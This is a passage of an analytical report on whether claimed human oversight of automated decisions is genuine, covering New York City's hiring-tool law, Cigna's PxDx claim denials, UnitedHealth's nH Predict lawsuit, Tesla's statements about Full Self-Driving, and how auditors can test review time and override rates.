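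The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the city's technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration could show an inspector how a manager sees the scores and whether the manager can advance someone without opening the application. But the department declined to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. *Null Compliance* had stated that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive investigations and that the department rarely conducted them.

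*Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A fine that large would deter most employers from making a false claim if they thought anyone might check it. But in the inequality B > p × q × L, p was close to zero for an employer that published nothing, so the size of the fine had little effect.

### Changes in 2026

The department is now better placed to check. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the city has given him more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine represented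 the administration at an October council hearing on AI, and the administration's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

More inspectors will raise p only if they visit employers that have published nothing. *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill introduced in the New York City Council in May, would create an AI oversight office inside the department with an online portal for complaints. This would fix the hotline, but complaints would still depend on applicants knowing that something was wrong.

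New York State Assembly's *NY A09601* (2026), a state bill introduced in January, would instead prohibit employers from using automated systems for employment decisions without meaningful human review before the final decision. Employers would also have to tell applicants about any such system, so they couldn't avoid giving notice by understating how much they rely on its score. But they would all have to report that a meaningful review took place, including those whose managers are too busy to do one.

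### The triggers in California and Colorado

Two state laws due to apply from 1 January 2027 set thresholds for human involvement that differ from New York City's. California's privacy rules exempt decisions by a trained reviewer who analyses the output and has authority to change the result. The business lobby CalChamber (2025) had argued that the right to opt out should cover only decisions made without human involvement. In its response to public comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency said it aimed the rules at this kind of use because it carries a higher risk.

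Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The firm noted in May that a lawsuit by x.AI could still delay the new law. An article in the National Law Review interprets material influence as playing "a meaningful role" in the decision, a standard that is much easier to meet than either of the other tests.

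The same manager could therefore bring her employer under one law and not another:

| What the manager does | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every application and gives the score the most weight | Applies | Doesn't apply, if she has the training and authority | Probably applies |
| Reads every application and counts the score equally with two other factors | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, if she has the training and authority | Probably applies |
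| Approves every recommendation without reading | Applies | Applies | Applies |

All three laws cover the manager who reads nothing, so her employer has a reason to describe her as one of the other managers. The employer would say in New York that the score was one of several equally weighted factors, and in California that she analysed each case. In Colorado it would have to say that the score played no meaningful role, which may be hard to believe when it pays for the software.

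A drawback of Colorado's low threshold is that employers with careful managers must also comply. But the duties are lighter than in the 2024 law. Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that the legislature dropped the impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and kept mainly notices and explanations for people who receive an adverse decision. Employers therefore gain less by denying that the score mattered, as under the new British rule, but applicants lose some protection.

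### Whether a precise definition supplies a script

Employers can hardly report accurately if they don't know what the law requires. The British employers who thought a manager's click made their tools "decision support" might have realised their mistake sooner if they had read a list like California's. A precise rule also makes ignorance a weaker excuse. Once New York wrote that a score counts if it outweighs every other criterion, a large employer could no longer plausibly say it thought the law covered only full automation.

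The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins advises companies on how to meet each condition of California's exception. This is good advice for a company that follows all of it, but a dishonest employer could use the same list to decide what to write. It can prove the reviewer's training with a certificate and authority with a job description, then claim in a policy document that the reviewer does the required analysis. The paperwork would be convincing even if the reviewer had never opened an application.

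A vague test only partly avoids this problem. It has no specific conditions for an employer to repeat, but the employer can still write that its managers "make the final decision", and an inspector would find that claim harder to disprove. An honest employer would also have to pay a lawyer to guess what "materially" means.

It seems better to keep the definition precise and choose conditions that can be checked against records. New York's test of how much weight a score carries would work fairly well for employers that combine scores by formula, because an inspector could read the settings and recalculate the ranking. It works badly for a manager who forms an overall impression, since she assigns no weights. The number of applications she opened before rejecting people would be more informative than any percentage her employer might supply.

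The city could also require employers that claim to be exempt to say so publicly, name the tool and briefly explain how they use its output. The EU's AI Act requires something similar of providers that classify their systems as not high-risk. Some employers would copy the wording of the rule, but even they would have made a specific claim that an inspector could test. For example, if applicants with low scores and excellent experience almost never got an interview, the employer would have trouble defending the claim that scores and experience counted equally.

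## Doctors' sign-off on automated insurance denials

An employer in New York City can avoid the hiring law by claiming that a score counted for little. American health insurers have less freedom, because many states let them refuse payment on medical grounds only if a clinician makes the decision. In California, section 1367.01(e) of the Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request for care "for reasons of medical necessity". Insurers often promise the same in their policies. A doctor who signs a denial is therefore reporting that they judged the case, even if they only rubber-stamped it.

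### How PxDx worked

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his health plan, refused to pay $350 for the test. A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

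She had used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". ProPublica described how it worked from internal documents and interviews with former employees:

1. Cigna listed certain tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justified each one.
2. When a patient's doctor sent a bill, software compared the codes for the procedure and the diagnosis with the list.
3. If the codes matched, Cigna paid automatically.
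4. If they didn't, the claim went to a medical director, who signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off on 50 denials. Alan Muney, whose team created the list, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He was defending the system, which he thought had saved billions of dollars by cheaply denying claims for unnecessary care.

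The savings depended on the doctors spending very little time. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial, which a nurse screens before a doctor reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for many inexpensive tests without question. Before adding a nerve test to the list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that the change would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If an ordinary review cost $200, reviewing those claims properly would have cost almost $3.6 million. Cigna would have lost money on the denials, so a strictly enforced rule would probably have led it to keep paying for the test.

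### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

The director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At the average speed, this would have taken her about 40 hours, or an hour each working day. Spending one minute on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 5,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 16 doctors.

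Some reviews may have taken longer than the average, but few could have been careful. The doctors could have spent a full minute on at most 6,000 claims, or 2%, and only if they had spent no time on the rest.

What the 1.2 seconds measured is less clear, because ProPublica took the figure from internal documents and did not explain how Cigna had calculated it. If it covered only the final click, a doctor might have read through the batch beforehand. The former doctor's account makes this unlikely, but that account comes from one anonymous person. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

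### Cigna's reply

In a press release, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. The company said that PxDx covered about 50 low-cost procedures and ran only after treatment, so it kept nobody from getting care. A longer Cigna statement added that the system automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, and that medical directors reviewed those where the codes didn't match. A patient's doctor could appeal, or resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code.

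Cigna described the review in more detail in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their cases. It said the directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could then approve the denial. According to Cigna, they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't give another.

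Much of this doesn't affect whether doctors reviewed the denials. California's rule requires a clinician only for a denial or a change, so Cigna was allowed to automate the 94%. The dispute over the word "algorithm" doesn't matter much either, because neither a list of codes nor an AI system is a licensed physician.

The description of what the directors looked at is more relevant. If it is accurate, they saw something before signing. However, the software had already compared the codes with the policy, so a director who saw little beyond the codes and the policy might catch a matching error but would learn almost nothing new about the patient. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

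People at Cigna may have believed that a doctor's signature counted as a review. A former official who helped conceive the programme said he and his colleagues had thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers had approved it. His account makes a deliberate lie less likely, but it also means Cigna knew the signature might not count.

### What the California court has decided

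Customers sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that it had broken both California's rule and its own promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that doctors were making the decisions, because the plaintiffs themselves said doctors were using PxDx.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that a promise of a decision by a medical director could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. On a motion to dismiss, he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, including the 1.2 seconds, so his ruling interprets Cigna's promise only for that motion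 and does not establish what its doctors did.

The judge made one finding based on evidence, and it favoured Cigna. Three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx. One of Cigna's medical officers stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and there were no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely hid its use of PxDx but offered no evidence of this.

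He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. The remaining claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so the plaintiffs may be able to win without proving that it should have paid.

Cigna (2025) admitted in its answer to the complaint that it used the PxDx process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Cigna treats the directors' sign-off as part of that process, so it was not conceding that software made the decisions.

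By 24 August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a class of customers. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit in Connecticut has the same witnesses. The documents and testimony should show how Cigna arrived at the 1.2 seconds, but the court may not rule on it for a year or more.

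### UnitedHealth and the predicted stay

The lawsuit against Cigna's competitor UnitedHealth is more about whether staff could depart from a computer's prediction than about how quickly doctors worked. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people.

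In November 2023, patients and the estates of others sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used the predictions in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for care. According to their complaint, managers expected staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction and disciplined those who didn't. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, an employee could have kept one patient longer only by sending others home earlier than predicted.

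UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states instead that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. According to the memorandum, they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review each patient's clinical information individually. Becker’s *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, said the tool isn't used to make coverage decisions.

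Both accounts could be partly right. Suppose a coordinator refers a patient to a physician as soon as the predicted stay ends, because the coordinator's manager will ask about any delay. The physician may read the file carefully and make the decision himself, but the prediction has determined which cases he sees and when. If his manager also judges him against the predictions, he may have little opportunity to disagree with them, even though he has the authority.

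The court has let the plaintiffs look for evidence of such pressure. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about this care. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on whether the tool was designed to replace physicians' decisions and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, but it does not have to produce the source code or data.

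The order left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage. It cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth's staff took over reviews at the same time, so the software may not be the main cause.

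Widely shared social media posts reported as breaking news that UnitedHealth was denying care with an AI that had a 90% error rate. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises insurers, corrected them in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026). The lawsuit behind the posts was almost three years old, and the 90% figure is an allegation based on how often patients won their appeals. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be much lower. In August 2026 the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

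### What newer laws require

California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, explicitly applies the older rule about clinicians to AI, algorithms and "other software tools". These tools may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers reviews before and after treatment. A medical director who saw only billing codes and a coverage policy would have trouble meeting that test, regardless of what the insurer called its software.

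SB 1120 also lets regulators inspect the tools and requires written policies on their use and oversight. But it doesn't require insurers to record how long the clinician spent on a review or which documents she opened. An insurer could therefore have a detailed policy and a signature on every denial but no evidence that anyone had read a file.

Other states have passed similar rules without such a requirement. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited automated systems from making adverse decisions "wholly or partly", and its insurance commissioner can inspect at any time how reviewers use them. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical denial individually, using independent judgment and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Under rules like these, an inspector could ask for activity logs, but the insurer might not have kept them.

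Many patients also fall outside state laws. Judge Drozd held that California's older rule can apply to insured employee plans because it regulates insurance, but state insurance law largely does not apply to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves. Federal law also overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage, which is why the Minnesota plaintiffs are left arguing that UnitedHealth broke its promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

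The federal agency that runs Medicare told Medicare Advantage insurers in February 2024 that they must assess a patient's condition and can't end care solely because the stay an algorithm predicted is over. In January 2026 the agency began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain procedures in traditional Medicare. A clinician must make any decision not to pay, but the companies receive a share of the money they save, which gives them a financial reason to keep the clinician's review short.

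### What Cigna's records leave out

Cigna counted its doctors' cases to manage their work, and nobody had a reason to make the doctors look careless, so these counts are more convincing than a signature that Cigna needed for legal reasons. Such records will be less convincing in future if insurers expect courts to read them. An insurer could set its software to keep each claim on the screen for a minute before the doctor can sign, whether or not she reads it.

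The records also start only when a claim reaches a medical director, so they omit earlier work on the rules that sorted it. Cigna says more than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test. Physicians may have spent weeks choosing those codes, and if they chose well, another doctor would have little to add to most claims. This is a good argument for letting insurers automate simple denials openly, but a weaker defence of a signed denial letter, because whoever wrote the list knew nothing about van Terheyden. Writing the list also wouldn't count as human involvement under the ICO's draft test in the UK.

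The time a doctor spends reviewing a claim doesn't establish whether the decision is right. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency would be hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid more than seven months after the blood test. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without further review.

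## Tesla's accounts of who is driving

Cigna has consistently said that doctors made the decisions on its PxDx denials. Tesla, by contrast, has told regulators and courts that the human drives its cars, while telling customers that the car drives itself or soon will.

### Levels, permits and disengagements

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the car only warns the driver or helps for a moment, and at Level 1 it either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2 it does both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person must take over when the car signals them to. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over as long as it stays within set conditions, and a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere.

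In California, the threshold for human involvement falls between Levels 2 and 3. In 2020, when Tesla began letting customers try its city-driving software, companies needed a permit to test anything above Level 2 on public roads and had to report disengagements, the moments when the system gives up control or the human takes over. According to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022), above Level 2 Tesla would also have had to disclose every crash on a public road, even one under manual control, and the state would have published the reports.

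SAE's levels describe the role that the manufacturer gives the driver, not how well the software drives. The same program could be Level 2 if the manufacturer tells the driver to supervise, and Level 4 if the manufacturer takes over that responsibility. The manufacturer therefore has some choice about which rules apply, like the New York employers that decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers their software.

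### What Tesla told the department

Tesla released a test version of "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) to some owners in October 2020. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) emailed Tesla to ask what the software did, because the company might have needed a permit. A Tesla lawyer, Eric Williams, replied that the city-driving feature "does not make it autonomous under the DMV's definition", according to Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2*.

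Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that Tesla sent a letter that November listing things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. In December, Williams wrote that even the final release would stay at Level 2. Tesla did not expect any change that would "shift the responsibility" for the whole driving task to the system, according to The Deep Dive. Tesla also told the state that it had tested no autonomous vehicles on California's roads in 2020, according to CarBuzz's *Tesla Confirms Full Self Driving Fallacy We All Knew*.

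The Level 2 classification seems to have been right, since software that can't respond to an ambulance needs a human to watch the road. But it also meant that the public didn't get the best evidence of how much driving the human did. Disengagement reports would have shown how often owners had to take over from the software. Tesla didn't have to file them because taking over in a Level 2 car counts as ordinary driving.

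### What Tesla told everyone else

The table includes Tesla's other descriptions of the same technology. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, quotes a Tesla commercial. The Verge Today quotes a forecast by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) quotes the company's website. The table also includes the December 2020 letter, as quoted by Carscoops, a remark by Tesla's lawyer reported on the investor site Webull, and a motion that Tesla (2025) filed in the Florida lawsuit.

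| Date | Audience | What Tesla said |
|---|---|---|
| By early 2019 | Customers (commercial) | The person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" |
| December 2020 | California DMV | Neither Autopilot nor FSD "is an autonomous system" |
| January 2021 | Investors | Musk was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year |
| From May 2021 | Customers (website) | The system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat" |
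| July 2025 | Judge in the California case | Cars with FSD "are currently not capable of driving themselves" |
| August 2025 | Florida court | The driver "alone caused the crash" |

Tesla avoided permits and reduced its liability if the human was driving. But customers would pay more for a car that drove itself, so Tesla had a reason to understate the human's role when marketing its cars.

Tesla could reply that the statements don't conflict, because the letters described the present and the marketing described what the cars were designed to do eventually. It also told customers that the features "require a fully attentive driver". Musk may well have believed his forecast. But on a call in March 2021, Tesla's director of Autopilot software told the DMV that Musk's claim did "not match engineering reality", according to the department's memo. Two months later, Tesla's website was advertising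 trips that required no action from the driver, though at least some people at the company knew how far the software was from that.

The commercial is harder to defend as a forecast, because it also said that the car was driving itself. According to the Florida court's order, Tesla staged parts of the commercial, and one car crashed during filming.

### The case over the names

The DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and with its website's promise of trips without any action by the driver. The DMV dates its accusations to November 2023, but in August 2022 The Drive's *Tesla Falsely Advertises Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Tech* had already published a complaint with one of the same case numbers. The later date may refer to an amended version.

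An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found that Tesla's use of both names was misleading and broke state law. The department adopted those findings on 16 December. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

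The department did not dispute that the system was Level 2. Its case depended on that, because it argued that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles in 2021 and still couldn't in 2025. Tesla's insistence that a human was driving made it harder to defend a website that told customers they wouldn't need to drive.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California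 Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026) reports that Tesla also discontinued Autopilot itself in the United States and Canada.

Four days before that announcement, Tesla had sued to overturn the decision. It told a Los Angeles court that the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Tesla had also argued that the department had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016. It is reasonable to object when a regulator tolerates a name for years and then calls it unlawful, but the delay didn't make the name any clearer to customers.

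Tesla paid no penalty under the department's decision. Californian customers who say its self-driving claims misled them had won an order letting them sue as a class, but a federal appeals court threw it out in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Unless the courts certify a class, the customers will have to sue individually, which is expensive.

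### Benavides v. Tesla

In the Florida lawsuit, Tesla used its position that the human drives as a defence. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was on his way home to Key Largo in a Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

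The court's pretrial order contains evidence for both sides. McGee admitted that watching the road was his job. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. But the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, and did not warn him about any of them. Tesla's manual said Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road.

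Tesla also had records showing that he had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. After a strikeout, he frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee was not a defendant and won't pay his share, according to The Express Tribune (2025).

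The division of fault matters a great deal to Tesla. Each percentage point that moves from Tesla to the driver reduces its compensatory damages by $1.29 million. Tesla also argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages it actually owes. If the courts agree and award the maximum, each point would be worth four times as much:

$1.29 million + 3 × $1.29 million = $5.16 million

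Tesla would then owe about $170 million in total at 33% of the fault, and about $52 million at 10%. In its motion, Tesla argued that McGee's share should be 100%, or at least much closer to 100% than to 67%.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where business groups backed it in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla and want the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the cap, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed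 the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling appears to have followed.

### The missing crash data

The two sides also fought over a file called the collision snapshot, which showed what the car's cameras had detected before the crash. Tesla said it didn't have the file. It told the plaintiffs it couldn't access the car's computers because it understood that the Florida Highway Patrol had them, according to another order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The Spokesman-Review reports that the plaintiffs turned to a hacker who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, and that he retrieved the snapshot.

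Tesla then found its own copy. Its lawyer called the company's data handling "clumsy" but denied that Tesla had hidden anything, according to *Tesla denied having fatal crash data until a hacker found it*. The judge found no bad faith, according to Tesla's motion, and ruled that the episode was irrelevant to punitive damages. But she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". One of their experts later told the press she thought the jury had awarded the punitive damages because of a cover-up.

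The judge's finding supports Tesla's claim that it made an honest mistake. But the plaintiffs still went without important evidence of what the car had detected, just as they would have if Tesla had hidden the file. Few crash victims could hire someone to extract such evidence.

### Counting the last 30 seconds

About 1.65 seconds before McGee's car hit the Tahoe, Autopilot switched itself off and showed a visual alert. At 62 mph, the car covered about 46 metres in that time. An attentive driver would have needed most of that time to react, so McGee had no realistic chance of stopping after the alert. A company that counted only crashes with Autopilot on at the moment of impact could still have recorded this crash as under human control.

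A later federal rule prevents this. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Manufacturers must therefore report a crash even if the system switches off just before it. To avoid a report, McGee's car would have had to hand over control more than 800 metres before the junction, early enough for the driver to use it.

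However, the window also catches crashes in which the system played no part, such as when a driver switches it off, drives normally for 20 seconds and then runs a red light. This is acceptable in a reporting rule, because a report doesn't assign blame, but the totals are not a count of crashes that the software caused. The order also depends on manufacturers knowing when their systems were on, so a company that collects less data may report fewer crashes. The level of automation still matters, because the order sets a lower severity threshold for reporting crashes that involve systems above Level 2.

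### Whether McGee was a moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over the system's actions. This makes the system and its maker look better than they should.

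This description fits Tesla's behaviour better than McGee's. Tesla knew from its records that McGee often failed to supervise the car, let him keep using Autopilot on a road its manual ruled out, and then argued that he alone caused the crash. McGee fits the description poorly because he was pressing the accelerator, could have braked at any time, and had 11 seconds in which a glance at the road would have been enough to warn him.

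The jury didn't accept that argument, but blaming the driver still helped Tesla. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, which took $86.4 million off Tesla's compensatory damages. Unless the victims can recover that money from McGee separately, they bear the loss instead of him.

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the "blame the driver" strategy may no longer work with juries. One verdict is not enough to tell, especially if the dispute over the data made this jury angrier. Tesla had won an earlier trial, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

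### Tesla's case

Tesla argues that it tells drivers to supervise and that they can always take over. Drivers have to enable Autosteer while parked and accept its limits. Each time they use it, they get a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take control. According to Tesla's motion, McGee received one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. He knew that the car wouldn't stop for a stop sign, and he told the police that he had looked down.

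Drivers can also override the system when they shouldn't. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a Texas family's home, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. It would therefore be unfair to say that the car drove itself into the house.

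The Chamber of Commerce adds that the features the plaintiffs wanted were not standard in 2019. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber warns that such braking could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there, and that large verdicts will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features.

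The argument about braking is persuasive, since in Tesla's tests no top-rated car of 2019 could have avoided the crash. The argument about warnings is weaker. According to the court's order, McGee received no alert in the last 66 seconds before the impact except the one when Autopilot switched itself off. If Tesla's count is also right, nearly all the warnings came more than a minute before the impact. Baum and Laux's definition of oversight requires a person to be both able and ready to take over.

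Tesla's software already detected when McGee wasn't paying attention and turned Autopilot off. Tesla could have kept it off for a week after several strikeouts, instead of letting him restore it by shifting into Park and back into Drive.

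## How an auditor can test a claim of human oversight

Tesla could tell from its own records that George McGee kept failing to watch the road. An auditor checking whether managers really review the output of an employer's hiring software usually has less evidence, often just a policy document and a list of approvals. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that point to an organisational chart and assume it proves human oversight.

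A chart proves only that somebody has the job. The auditor needs to establish that a competent person with authority saw the relevant material, had time to consider it, and could and did affect outcomes. Each of these needs its own evidence:

| What the employer has to show | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The manager's results on past applications that experts have already assessed | A training certificate proves attendance, not skill |
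| Authority | Past reversals that stood, and the targets she works under | A job description may grant powers that nobody dares to use |
| Relevant material | A record of which files she opened before deciding | She may open a file without reading it |
| Time | Hours worked divided by number of cases | The average hides the cases she skipped |
| Ability to change the outcome | A live demonstration, and the gap between her decision and the rejection email | She may have the ability but never use it |
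| Actual effect | Overrides and planted errors | A good system gives her little to correct |

Employers often assume that the people overseeing an AI system have authority over its decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined common beliefs about human oversight and found many of them overly optimistic (EDPS, 2025). They include the beliefs that human operators have the authority to decide and a working way to override the system. An auditor can check both by asking the manager to reverse a rejection, watching the attempt, and then finding out what happened to the last ten reversals.

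The auditor should also check which cases reach the manager. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent those reviewers are. If software rejects 6,000 applicants before they reach the manager's queue, even perfect records of that queue will not include them. The auditor therefore needs to start from the list of everyone who applied.

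### Review time

Suppose a manager spends 40 hours on 10,000 applications:

40 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 10,000 = 14.4 seconds each

The manager spent 40 hours on 10,000 applications, or 14.4 seconds on each, which is too short to read a CV and a set of written answers. At five minutes each, she could have read 480 applications, or 4.8% of them. An auditor can make this calculation with only a timesheet and a count of applications, and it can disprove a claim that she considered every case.

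It can't prove that she considered any of them. The average also doesn't show how she divided her time. She might have spent three minutes on each of the 700 applicants with the highest scores, which takes 35 hours, and less than two seconds on each of the other 9,300. Cigna's 1.2 seconds was an average too. A record of how long she had each file open would show how the time was divided, although she may have been on the phone while a file was open.

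A short review can still be a good one. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. It also made them more confident, so an auditor shouldn't rely on reviewers' own opinions of how well they check.

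### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that human reviewers change. Companies can calculate it easily, and regulators ask for the records used to calculate it. The ICO, the British regulator, says in its audit toolkit page *Human review* that it expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it.

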